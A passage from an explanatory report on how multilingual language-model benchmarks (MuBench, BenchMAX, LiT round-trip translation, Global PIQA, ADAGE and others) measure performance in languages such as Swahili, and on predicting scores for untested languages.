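GPT-4o also took the test, in a different format that required it to write the exact answer, and scored 78% in English. The paper's text reports notable drops in Tagalog and Burmese, but its chart shows 77% for Tagalog and 58% for Burmese. The same chart shows 57% for Turkish, 52% for Azerbaijani and 65% for German, against 72% for Kazakh. GPT-4o is very unlikely to be worse at German than at Kazakh. More plausibly, its answers in some languages did not match the required form, which could also explain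 part of the Burmese drop. The open models, which did not have to write an answer, are also weak in Burmese, so some of that drop is probably real.

People who write in Swahili often mix in English, and Han and colleagues made a version of the test for mixed text. They randomly switched the instructions, question and answer options into other languages. Small models often did better on these items than on single-language ones because the mixed items included some English, which helped them. This advantage disappeared in larger models, and the Qwen models handled mixed text better than the Gemma models. However, an item can combine Arabic, Russian and Thai, which is far from how people mix two languages, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would work in a Swahili chat service.

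### Whether a larger model helps

Buyers often assume that a larger model will be better in every language and that its weak languages will catch up with English. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BenchMAX*, tested both ideas on ten tasks in 17 languages, including Swahili. Three native speakers corrected each machine-translated item in almost all of the tasks. The team measured the gap to English as

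GAP = Σ max(s(en) − s(l), 0) / (n − 1)

where the sum runs over the languages other than English, s(l) is the score in language *l*, and *n* counts all the languages including English. Because of the "max", a language in which the model beats English counts as zero, so strength in one language can't cancel weakness in another.

Larger models had higher averages with few exceptions, but in most families the larger model had the smaller GAP on only slightly more than half of the tasks. In the clearest case, Gemma 2, the 27-billion-parameter version had a higher average than the 9-billion one on almost every task but a larger GAP on most of them. Han and colleagues likewise found that the gap does not consistently shrink as models get larger.

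The results for four sizes of Qwen3 on MMLU-ProX suggest why.

| Qwen3 size | English (%) | Hindi (%) | Wolof (%) | English minus Wolof (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 59.2 | 47.1 | 5.6 | 53.6 |
| 8B | 63.3 | 52.3 | 1.3 | 62.0 |
| 14B | 68.6 | 58.8 | 11.5 | 57.1 |
| 32B | 71.8 | 62.4 | 26.1 | 45.7 |

A model has to reach a certain size before it can do anything in Wolof. Until then, only its English improves, so the gap between the two languages widens. The gap narrows once English starts to level off and Wolof starts to improve quickly. On MuBench, Qwen2.5's gap between English and Swahili also widens and then narrows, from 15 points at the smallest size to 24 at 7B and 20 at 72B. Han and colleagues note that the gap begins to close only when a model nears its ceiling in English.

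Wolof scores below 10% are worse than guessing, so the two smaller models were probably failing to give usable answers. The 8B model did worse than the 4B one in both Wolof and Zulu, so choosing the next size up doesn't guarantee an improvement in a language that both handle poorly.

The gap between a model's scores in English and another language is the wrong thing to compare when choosing a model for that language. Gemma 2 27B can have a larger gap than a smaller Gemma 2 model and still be better in Swahili, because the gap grows whenever English improves faster. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen found the same tension between high overall scores and even scores across languages.

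### Whether the leaderboard tested the right skill

The ranking of models also changes with the task. Huang and colleagues ranked four small models on their own tests and compared the results with a ranking from older multiple-choice tests, including XCOPA. Qwen2.5-7B came last on the older tests but first at both following instructions and writing code. Aya-Expanse-8B, which its developers designed for many languages, came second on the older tests and last on the newer ones.

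Most multilingual tests require a model only to read the language, which is a larger problem for someone building a chat service. Qwen2.5-72B beat Gemma 2 27B on average in instruction following, coding and reasoning. But when the two translated mathematics problems from English into Swahili, Gemma scored 38.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and Qwen scored 13.5. When Huang and colleagues had each model solve the problems in its own Swahili translation, Gemma kept 98% of its score on the human translations and Qwen kept 71%. Qwen's Swahili was evidently bad enough to lose information needed to solve the problems. Multiple-choice scores would not reveal this weakness, which would matter a great deal to anyone reading the model's replies.

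### Checking whether a model gives the same answers

Accuracy alone can't tell a buyer why a model is weak in Swahili. Because MuBench asks the same questions in every language, Han and colleagues could also measure how often a model chooses the same answer in two languages, whether or not the answer is right. They call this multilingual consistency:

MLC(l, l′) = (1/N) Σ 1[cᵢ = c′ᵢ]

Here *N* is the number of questions, cᵢ and c′ᵢ are the model's choices on question *i* in languages *l* and *l′*, and the bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. The gap in accuracy between the two languages limits how high consistency can be. A model that gets 80% right in English and 60% in Swahili must answer at least 20% of the questions differently, so its consistency can't exceed 80%.

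Suppose a model does badly in Swahili. If its Swahili answers mostly match its English ones, including the wrong ones, it probably lacks the knowledge in any language, and the buyer needs a more capable model. If the answers often differ, the model may have the knowledge in English but fail to use it in Swahili. In that case, a model with better Swahili or a translation step is more likely to help.

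Consistency between languages is informative only alongside accuracy. On MultiNLI, the source of XNLI's format, Gemma 3 1B gave the same answer in English and a second language 93% of the time but got only 33% of the items right, the same as guessing. It was most likely giving nearly every item the same label. To compare pairs of languages fairly, Han and colleagues divide consistency by the average accuracy in the two languages. On that measure, answers agree most between related languages, and almost perfectly between Croatian and Serbian.

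### What newer models have overtaken

Most of the scores above are old. The GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Gemma models in MuBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and the 2025 version of *MuBench* by Han, Zhang and colleagues already had the same main results. BenchMAX tested models of similar age. Its best average on MGSM, extended to 17 languages, was 84.2%, and newer models score much higher. Vals AI, which runs its own leaderboards, has archived its MGSM page because the test is close to saturated. Even in Bengali, the weakest language, the best score there was 90.4%.

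These scores aren't a good basis for choosing between current models, and the strongest models probably won't show 20-point gaps in Burmese or Yoruba on easy material. In Anthropic's table, the strongest Claude model scores nearly as well in Yoruba as in English, but the smallest scores well below its English level, so a buyer who needs a small, cheap model still has to check how well it handles their language.

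*PluraMath* tests more recent models on harder material. It has 500 mathematics problems in 18 languages not covered by PolyMath, the test it is based on. These languages include Amharic, Odia, Kazakh and Upper Sorbian, which has about 13,000 native speakers. The problems come in four levels of difficulty. Each level counts twice as much as the one below, so the hardest problems make up 8/15 of the score.

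Of the 27 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the most stable across languages. On average, the models scored 2.15 points lower in the new languages than in the well-resourced ones. The gap was 0.67 points in Greek and Polish and 4.86 in Amharic and Chuvash. A language's resource class correlated with its place in the ranking (ρ = 0.65), so models in 2026 still tend to score lower in languages with fewer resources.

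These gaps look small partly because the scores are low. *PluraMath* capped each reply at about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and many models reached the limit before they finished reasoning. That lowers scores in every language and leaves less room for a gap. It may also penalise Amharic more than Polish, because the same problem takes more tokens in Amharic. On the original 18 languages, *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported 54.6 for Qwen3-235B with reasoning and 52.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *PluraMath* is good evidence that gaps persist on hard problems, but it provides little evidence of how well a model would do with a higher token limit.

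### When the service chooses the model

Some services send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large model. Users then get a mixture of the two, which no leaderboard scores. Often the small model answers first, and the service passes the question on if that model's confidence is below a threshold. If models are more confident in some languages than in others, a single threshold will send a smaller share of the questions in those languages to the large model.

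Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this in English, Bangla (Bengali), Hindi and Urdu. They paired a small and a larger model from each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. The tests were Belebele for reading comprehension, the short version of MMLU-ProX, and SIB-200, which asks for the topic of a sentence. Their procedure was:

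1. Turn the small model's scores for the answer options into probabilities, and take the difference between the two highest as its confidence. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 give a confidence of 0.20.
2. Pool the questions from all four languages, rank them by confidence, and pass the least confident half to the larger model. This amounts to one threshold for every language.
3. Compare the result with passing on the least confident half *within* each language, and with passing on a random half.

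With one threshold for all four languages, the gap between the highest and lowest share of questions passed to the larger model ranged from 3.4 to 30.3 points, depending on the test and the model family. The gap was largest for Qwen3 on Belebele. English had the lowest share in five of the nine combinations of test and family, Bangla in three and Urdu in one. On average, 44% of English questions went to the larger model, compared with 53% in Bangla, 52% in Urdu and 51% in Hindi. English accuracy was 1.35 points lower than it would have been with equal shares, and accuracy in the other three languages was 0.26 to 0.56 points higher.

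The shared threshold did not disadvantage languages with fewer resources in most of these cases, contrary to a common worry. The small models are less confident in Bangla and also make more mistakes there, so sending more Bangla questions onwards is reasonable. Sending an equal share of each language's questions onwards made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy in seven of the nine combinations. The weakest language's accuracy was as high or higher with the shared threshold in eight of the nine.

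Using confidence to choose which questions to pass on was the weaker part of the system. On reading and topic tasks, passing on the half of the questions where the small model was least confident scored 1.4 to 5.6 points higher than passing on a random half. On MMLU-ProX questions, it did no better than random for two of the three model families, because the small models were often confident and wrong. A router that works on simple questions in Swahili may therefore not help on hard ones.

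The study simulated routing from stored answers, using small models, multiple-choice questions and four languages. Commercial services may use much larger models and better signals, but the practical lesson still applies. On Belebele, the larger Qwen3 model averaged 74.5% over the four languages, while the routed system averaged 66.3%. A buyer who chose the service for the large model's score would get about 8 points less, so a test in Swahili or Burmese should go through the service itself, with its router switched on. The buyer can also ask the provider what share of questions in that language reaches the larger model.

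## Testing with material written in the language

Most of the scores compared so far come from translated multiple-choice questions. These questions don't test writing, and they rarely test slang, idioms or knowledge of the places where people speak the language, so it matters whether a good score on them predicts good use of the language.

### Whether the scores match what users prefer

One way to check a benchmark is to compare its ranking of models with the preferences of people who use them. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) does this with ratings from LMArena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. The paper uses three open models of similar strength, each in one version that reasons before replying and one that doesn't, so there are six to rank. Spearman's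 rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

| Test | Correlation with users' ratings | Correlation with an English test of the same skill |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 (translated contest mathematics) | −0.09 | 0.94 |
| INCLUDE (local exam questions) | −0.26 | 0.83 |
| Round-trip translation | 0.94 | n/a |

The reasoning versions scored more than 20 points higher on MT-AIME24, but users didn't like their replies any better. Both conventional tests ranked the models in much the same order as English tests of mathematics and knowledge do.

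With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. But in such a small sample, correlations of −0.09 and −0.26 can't be distinguished from zero, or even from a moderate positive correlation. The comparison is also weak evidence about Swahili, because its seven languages (Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish) all have plenty of text.

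Skorobogat and colleagues also sorted the errors of one model, Qwen3-235B, by hand in 11 languages. In French, Russian and Thai, every error on the mathematics test was a failure of reasoning. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of the errors on INCLUDE came from not knowing a fact. The model had understood the questions, and they conclude that such benchmarks do not measure multilingual ability.

A multiple-choice test can detect when a model reads a language poorly. Weak models score close to guessing in languages such as Wolof, which suggests they can't read them. Once a model reads a language well, though, a higher score mostly reflects better reasoning or more knowledge. The test also doesn't measure writing. Qwen3-32B replied in Swahili to only about half of the Swahili mathematics problems, and a score based on the final number doesn't reflect this.

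### Sending a text through other languages and back

Skorobogat and colleagues' own benchmark, Lost in Translation (LiT), dates from April 2026 and makes the model write in every language it covers. It works as follows:

1. Take one of 200 English texts. Of these, 40 are academic abstracts, 120 test meaning beyond the literal words, such as politeness or implication, and 40 are informal, with slang and idioms.
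2. Have the model translate the text into a first language, translate the result into a second, and so on through a chain of four. The African chain is Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic.
3. Have the model translate the last version back into English.
4. Give the original and the returned English to a judge, the model Grok 4.1 Fast, which lists the differences and grades each as minor, major or critical.
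5. Subtract 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one.

Scores start at 100, and a translation usually needs 80 to count as usable. A text with four major errors just passes, one with a single critical error fails, and one with several critical errors can score below zero. Because the judge compares two English texts, nobody has to write reference translations, and the judge doesn't need to read Amharic.

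With eight chains, the benchmark has 1,600 samples. The table gives average scores for four of the 22 model versions tested.

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | African chain | South American chain | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning on | 88.9 | 85.1 | 58.5 | 28.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 87.6 | 84.2 | 74.8 | 3.5 | 39.2 |
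| GLM-5, reasoning on | 88.5 | 84.5 | 49.1 | 3.9 | 26.5 |

On the high-resource chains, the four models score within 3.4 points of one another. On the two low-resource chains, Gemini 3 Flash averages 75.4, which is still below the pass mark, and the next-best model averages 43.7. Gemini passed on 78.5% of the African texts but only 40.0% of the South American ones, which go through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Gemma 4 averages 39.2, but it did fairly well on one of the two chains and failed almost completely on the other.

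Qwen3-235B with reasoning answered 70.8% of the Swahili questions correctly on MMLU-ProX, the hard multiple-choice knowledge test described earlier, but a later version of the same model passed on 0.5% of the African texts in LiT. This fits the finding that another Qwen model wrote Swahili too poorly to preserve its own mathematics problems, but Swahili may not have caused the failures in LiT. The chain also includes Amharic, which Qwen3 does not officially support, and a failure in one language is enough to fail the whole chain.

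Informal text was the hardest category. On average, the models passed on 30.8% of informal texts, compared with 61.5% of texts that mainly test literal meaning and logic. Gemini 3 Flash passed on 80.3%. In a separate set of deliberately difficult sentences, idioms and cultural metaphors had the lowest pass rate, 35.3%, though that category has only 12 sentences. Skorobogat and colleagues' tables don't support their claim that reasoning consistently hurts informal translation, since GLM-5 passed on 45.9% of informal texts with reasoning and 33.1% without.

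### The limits of a round trip

A translation chain doesn't give a separate score for each language. If the Quechua version loses the meaning of a sentence, the Spanish and Guarani versions that follow lose it too, and the final score doesn't show where the loss happened. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing languages separately, as the M-GATE benchmark does for 29 languages.

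Even translating only into Swahili and back would leave a second ambiguity, because an error in the returned English can come from writing Swahili badly or from misreading it. Errors can also cancel out, since the same model does both translations and may understand its own odd Swahili when a native speaker would not. The judge never sees the Swahili.

A model might also hide an awkward translation by repairing it when translating back. The team read some of the outputs and found that stronger models tended to keep the awkwardness, because the prompt told them to translate faithfully. This eases the worry about repairs, but a model could still write Swahili that only it can follow. Having a different model translate back, and a native speaker read some of the intermediate translations, would solve most of this problem.

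The gap between models also depends on the penalties. When the judge instead gave each text an overall mark from 0 to 100, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 79.4 on the low-resource chains and the runner-up 64.4, a lead of 15 points rather than the 32 it had with penalties. The order of the top models stayed nearly the same, so LiT is better evidence of how models rank than of how far apart they are. Gemini was the only closed model in the comparison.

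Single-word tests can measure reading and writing separately. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) asks models to translate dictionary words into English to test understanding, and from English to test production. Its word lists cover 2,746 languages, far more than any test of sentences. Six strong multilingual models did poorly on it. A model can't write well without knowing the words, but knowing them isn't enough, so the test is most useful for ruling models out.

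### Cultural questions in a translated test

Round-trip texts begin in English, so they don't test local knowledge. Global MMLU, the translated knowledge test Anthropic uses to report Claude's scores, at least separates questions that depend on culture from those that don't. Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators review 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each of 57 subjects. If at least half of a question's annotators thought answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, the team labelled it culturally sensitive. They labelled 792 questions (28%) this way and the other 2,058 neutral.

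Among the questions labeled culturally sensitive that are tied to one culture, 86.5% concern Western culture, and about three-quarters of those require knowledge about the United States. African cultures account for 1.1%. Annotators labeled the English text, and the other 41 languages use the same labels. A Swahili score on the culturally sensitive questions therefore mostly measures how well a model can answer questions about the United States in Swahili.

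Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions in each language and then on each group separately. The table shows how much the rankings changed, averaged over the languages.

| Questions | Number of questions | Rank changes per language | Places moved per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2,058 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Culturally sensitive | 792 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

They take this as evidence that cultural content distorts rankings, but some of the difference would appear anyway. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The smaller group of questions also gives noisier scores. Comparing rankings on the 792 cultural questions with rankings on random sets of the same size would show how much of the difference is due to culture.

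The two groups also differ in subject. Humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions, while science, technology and mathematics make up 45% of the neutral ones. Qwen2.5-7B fell three places in French, German and Spanish on the sensitive questions, but this may only mean that it is stronger in science than in history.

Models in this study were more accurate on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones. The large open models, for example, averaged 66.8% and 61.6%. *The Art of Asking* (2025) found the opposite with 200 questions of each kind in English, German and Spanish. A model trained with translated prompts got 60.5% of the sensitive questions right and 67.7% of the neutral ones. Training with prompts adapted to each culture raised the two scores to 67.0% and 70.0%. The gain on sensitive questions is promising, but with so few questions, chance could explain part of it. Reporting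 both scores is more useful than reporting their average, but neither score shows what a model knows about Kenya or Tanzania.

### Local exams and everyday knowledge

Exams written in a country for its own students are one source of native questions. *INCLUDE* (2024) collects 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages and 52 countries. The questions are not translations, so they contain no translation errors, and many concern local matters such as regional history or traffic rules.

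INCLUDE's drawback is that each language has different questions. The subjects vary with the exams the team could find, and the exams vary in difficulty, sometimes within one language. If a model scores 80% in German and 65% in French, it may be weaker in French, or the French questions may be harder. Skorobogat and colleagues give the example of a driving test in one language and other subjects in another. INCLUDE therefore works well for comparing two models in French but not for comparing one model's French with its German.

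*Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday common sense with both translated items and items written in each language. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries built it. The native part has 100 items in each of 136 language varieties. Each item has a prompt and two possible answers, so guessing gets about half right. The writers aimed for questions that an average native speaker could answer, and about 60% of the items refer to things such as local dishes, festivals or customs. For 126 of the varieties, the writers rechecked their items in the original language at the end, and the team changed 7.3% of them.

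The parallel part has 103 English questions with little cultural content, translated into 131 varieties, each question with four answer choices. The best closed model scored 68 percentage points lower in its weakest language than in its strongest, so it scored at most 32% in the weakest, where guessing would be expected to get 25%. Harder questions or missing local knowledge can't explain a gap that large, because the questions are the same in every language and avoid local customs. The best open model averaged over 25 points less in sub-Saharan African languages than in European or East Asian ones.

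Some closed models averaged over 90% across all the languages, so the average again hides weak languages. With only 100 items per language, a score of 80% on the native part has a margin of error of about 8 points. That is precise enough to show that a model fails in a language, but often not precise enough to choose between two good models.

### Proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese

In *ADAGE*, Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) built native tests in three languages from proverbs. Each item describes a modern situation and asks which of four proverbs fits it. In one Japanese item, a mathematics teacher checks exam papers twice for misprints, and the answer is a proverb about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. Of the three wrong answers, one shares the right answer's theme, one has similar wording, and one comes from an unrelated theme. The July 2026 study covers 14 open models with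 up to 35 billion parameters.

| | Arabic | Amharic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 1,222 | 716 | 100 |
| Proverbs behind them (approximate) | 120 | 70 | 10 |
| Best score | 70.1% | 41.3% | 93.0% |
| Model with the best score | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Aya Expanse 32B |
| Test items flagged as doubtful by AI judges | 5% | 38% | 0% |

Each language is tested on different proverbs, which may not be equally hard, so the 29-point difference between Arabic and Amharic does not show how much worse the models are in Amharic. A model could also have learned some Japanese proverbs through close equivalents in English or Chinese.

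The Japanese score is the least certain. The data is split by proverb, with about 15% of the proverbs in the test set. The Japanese test therefore covers only about ten of the 69 Japanese proverbs, with ten situations for each. A model that happens to know those ten would score very well.

Haj Ahmed and Grissom report that models score 12 to 52 points lower on all three native tests than on a similar English one, but their table shows this drop only for the stronger models in Arabic and Amharic. In Japanese, 9 of the 14 models scored higher than in English.

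The best model's score of 41.3% in Amharic is 16 points above the guessing rate on 716 items, so the paper is wrong to call it close to chance. Most of the other models scored close to 25% and chose the three kinds of wrong answer about equally often, as they would if they could not read the text. The text itself may be part of the problem, because the proverbs are native but another model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the situations. On LiT's African chain, which ends in Amharic, that model passed on 1.5% of the texts.

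Other teams have had trouble with questions drafted by AI. Among the groups that wrote Global PIQA, one rejected AI drafts in Tamil as inadequate, and the two that reported figures kept only 14.6% and 22.0% of their drafts, while ADAGE's automatic filters kept more than 98% in every language. However, a native speaker read 100 of ADAGE's Amharic situations and found all of them coherent and appropriate, and leaving out the flagged items changed the leading models' scores by at most 1.3 points. The low Amharic scores probably reflect the models' ability, but having more native speakers answer the items would show how much of the shortfall comes from the test.

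### African suites and what counts as native

The regional suite *AfroBench* (2023) covers 15 tasks in African languages, including reading and writing. Shikwambane (2026) summarises its findings in *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* for Lelapa AI, which helped develop the benchmark. Models do far better in English than in African languages, their scores rise with the amount of digital text in a language, and specialised models can beat large general ones. Lelapa AI builds small specialised models itself, so buyers should check whether the last finding holds in the language they need.

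*IrokoBench* (2024) includes AfriXNLI, which extends XNLI to African languages. Its results for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, show that the gap between a model's scores in English and in other languages can depend heavily on the prompt. With one of the five prompts tested, the model scored 58.5% in English and averaged 51.5% over 16 African languages, a gap of 7 points. With another, it scored 86.2% and 54.2%, a gap of 32 points. The gap grew because the English score rose by almost 28 points, while the African average rose by less than 3.

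AfroBench and IrokoBench also show why a reader should check whether a test is native. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite both as examples of datasets created from scratch in their audit. But AfroBench mostly reuses existing datasets, and *Global PIQA* lists IrokoBench among human-translated benchmarks. If Uppadhyay and colleagues also counted IrokoBench as native, their figure for native content is somewhat too high.

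### Languages in which models do better than in English

English isn't always a model's best language, though measuring the gap to English assumes that it is. Moskvina and colleagues adapted the 40 English comprehension questions mentioned earlier into 11 other languages and gave them to people as well as to the models. In one question, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the task is to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. The table gives estimated accuracy in six of the languages.

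| Language | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Grok-3 (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

English ranked sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o scored 10 points higher in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has much less text. Grok-3's scores in its five best languages, including English, were too close to rank. The models came close to human accuracy in some Romance languages, but were about 40 points behind in Japanese.

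People scored between 94% and 98% in every language, so the questions were about equally easy for native speakers. Bad adaptation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the models' low Japanese scores.

The study by Moskvina and colleagues is good evidence that English need not come first, but its explanation is weak. They found that accuracy was higher in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish, but they chose Spanish as the reference point after seeing that it scored well. Their very small margins of error also come from thousands of answers in only 12 languages.

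Which language comes first also depends on the task. *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (2025) had models write sensible sentences in several languages, including Spanish, Dutch and Valencian, a variety of Catalan. English was clearly ahead on automatic scores and in the ratings of both AI judges and humans. *Be My Cheese?* (2025) graded three models on how well they carried cultural nuance from English into other languages. Hindi got 78.7%, French 76.9%, Spanish 60.4% and Portuguese 50.9%. Spanish and Portuguese scored well below Hindi even though more text exists in them, but these marks are hard to compare if different people graded each language. A model's strong reading of Spanish therefore doesn't reliably show how well it translates a joke or a slogan into Spanish.

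### Comparable tests and native tests

Most test material is still translated. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 56% of dataset-language pairs are translations from English, 36% are native and 8% are partly adapted. Europe and East Asia depend most on translation, and sub-Saharan Africa has the largest share of native content. The most culturally grounded tests tend to be those that communities built for a few languages, while tests that span many regions have less local content.

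The audit describes this as a trade-off between breadth and validity. A translated test asks the same questions in every language, so its scores can be compared directly, but what it measures may matter little to the people who speak the language. A native test is a better sample of what speakers say and know, but its score can't be compared directly with a score in another language. *Global PIQA* cites research by Wu and colleagues in which results on localised tests matched people's judgements of models better than results on translated tests did.

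Leaving culturally sensitive items out of a translated test can make it fairer but move it further from real use. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the items to leave out of MuBench. GPT-4o marked many more than human experts did, including items that merely mentioned religion or a particular region. The remaining items omit many of the subjects on which a local user might need help.

Scores on tests written separately in each language are somewhat easier to compare if people take the same tests. If native speakers get 95% in one language and 80% in another, a model's distance from those figures is more informative than its raw scores. In Moskvina and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored 1 point below people in Spanish, 12 in English and 39 in Japanese. The groups of people need to be similar in each language, because students who have just studied for an exam will score higher than volunteers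 recruited online.

Models can be compared within one language without this adjustment because they all answer the same items. On ADAGE's Arabic test, Gemma 3 27B beat Aya Expanse 32B by 6.8 points. That test has 1,222 items on about 120 proverbs, so the result is reasonable evidence that Gemma handles Arabic proverbs better. Aya Expanse led by 7 points in Japanese, but that test covers only about ten proverbs, too few to make the lead reliable.

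## Judging a language that has no benchmark

The world has roughly 7,000 languages. The 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited cover 219, and even Chang and Bafna's word-translation test covers only 2,746. Someone judging a model in a language without a test can predict the model's score from its scores in languages that have tests, or build a small test. A prediction is quicker and needs no speakers of the language, but it can be far off, whereas a small test gives direct evidence.

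### How to predict a score

Most predictions start from the amount of text a model learned from in each language. Developers rarely publish this, so researchers use page counts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English accounts for about 44% of its pages and Bengali for 0.11%. These predictions use the logarithm of the page count, so a rise from one million pages to ten million has the same effect as a rise from ten million to a hundred million.

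Predictions also use a language's distance from English, because models transfer what they learned in English more easily to similar languages. The URIEL database records features such as word order and case marking for many languages, and a formula turns the differences between two languages into one number. Some predictors also use the distance between the places where people speak the languages.

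A language's script matters because it affects tokenisation. The program that cuts text into tokens may keep a common English word whole but break a word in another language into many fragments. The average number of tokens per word measures this fragmentation.

A regression combines these inputs as follows:

1. Collect one model's scores on the same test in every language that has it.
2. Look up the inputs for each of those languages.
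3. Find the weights that bring the formula's output closest to the real scores: score = a + b × log₁₀(pages) − c × distance − d × tokens per word.
4. Leave out one language, fit the weights again without it, and compare the prediction with its real score. Repeat for every language. The average miss is the expected error.
5. Put the untested language's values into the formula.

As an invented example, suppose the fit gives a = −10, b = 9 and c = 20, with no weight on tokens. For a language with 100 million pages and a distance of 0.4, the formula predicts −10 + 72 − 8 = 54%.

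### How accurate predictions have been

*Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) built on a 2020 regression by Anne Lauscher and colleagues to predict the scores of mBERT and XLM-R on 11 tests after fine-tuning in English. The table shows the average prediction error for XLM-R when Ahuja's team left out one language at a time. The last column is for a method that learns from all 11 tests together.

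| Test | Languages | Plain average of the other languages (points) | Regression on one test (points) | Method using all the tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 14 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| XCOPA | 8 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| WikiANN | 32 | 15.2 | 10.1 | 9.2 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 19 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

An error of two points in predicting a language's XNLI score is only a small improvement, because using the average score of the other languages gives an error of three points. Over all 11 tests, the best method had about a quarter less error than this average.

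Those models are old, but a Japanese study from March 2026, *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?*, checked whether the same inputs still matter. Guo and Sasano tested six open models in up to 37 languages on Belebele, MMLU-ProX and round-trip translation from English. They measured how closely the scores followed syntactic distance from English, the amount of web text, and a weighted sum of the two. The table shows some of the correlations.

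| Test | Model | Distance | Web text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.41 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Belebele | Gemma 3 12B | −0.60 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-ProX | Qwen3-8B | −0.63 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Round-trip translation | Qwen3-8B | −0.61 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The two inputs complement each other. Korean, for example, scores lower in translation than its amount of web text would suggest, and its large distance from English accounts for the shortfall. Across all 18 combinations of model and test, the correlation for the weighted sum ranged from 0.60 to 0.87, so the two inputs together explain about a third to three-quarters of the variation between languages. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Guo and Sasano chose the weights that gave the highest correlation on the same data. They don't report prediction errors in points.

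For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026), native speakers translated 100 templates, which are school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers, into 14 languages besides English. The team generated 30,000 problems from them and ran open models of many sizes on these. They then fitted a regression that predicts a model's score from the language's resources, its grammatical distance, the model's size and whether the model reasons before answering. When they left out a language, they predicted a given model's score in it with an average error of 6.0 points, compared with about 10 for a plain average. Language resources had about three times as much effect as grammatical distance. They estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

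Adding the language inputs to the regression explained 92% of the differences in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models do in individual languages. So the regression can estimate how hard Estonian is for models in general, but not which models will do unusually badly in it. Several large models scored well below their predictions in Estonian. The largest error was in English, where Apertus-70B scored 23%, against a predicted 75%.

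Choosing between models is harder than estimating a score. In *Litmus (Re)Agent*, Mittal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that searches published papers and estimates missing results. To test it, they hid some of the papers and asked it 1,500 questions about their contents. Half asked for a score, and half for a comparison, such as which model summarises best in Kirundi.

| Evidence left in the papers | Average error (points) | Comparisons answered correctly (%) |
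|---|---|---|
| Same language, same model family | 9.4 | 29.3 |
| Same language, other models | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| Similar language, same model family | 9.0 | 33.3 |
| Distant language, same model family | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| Other languages and other models | 11.9 | 16.6 |
| All questions | 10.4 | 21.6 |

The estimates were off by about 9 points even when the papers covered the right language and model family, partly because papers test different versions of a model in different ways. The system answered comparison questions correctly about one time in five. Mittal and colleagues recommend using such estimates for planning, and direct testing for high-stakes decisions.

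### Why predictions fail where people need them most

All these error figures come from languages that have tests, which are not a random sample of languages. Guo and Sasano included only languages with more than 0.1% of Common Crawl's pages, which leaves out Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. The audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues includes only two Quechuan languages, and the Ethiopic, Khmer and Burmese scripts each appear in one to three benchmarks. For many untested languages, no tested language has a similar grammar, script and amount of text.

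A formula fitted on well-resourced languages can give implausible predictions for languages outside their range. With the invented weights above, a language with 10,000 pages and a distance of 0.4 would get a predicted score of 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Real scores level off near guessing, but the formula can't show where if it was fitted only on languages with higher scores.

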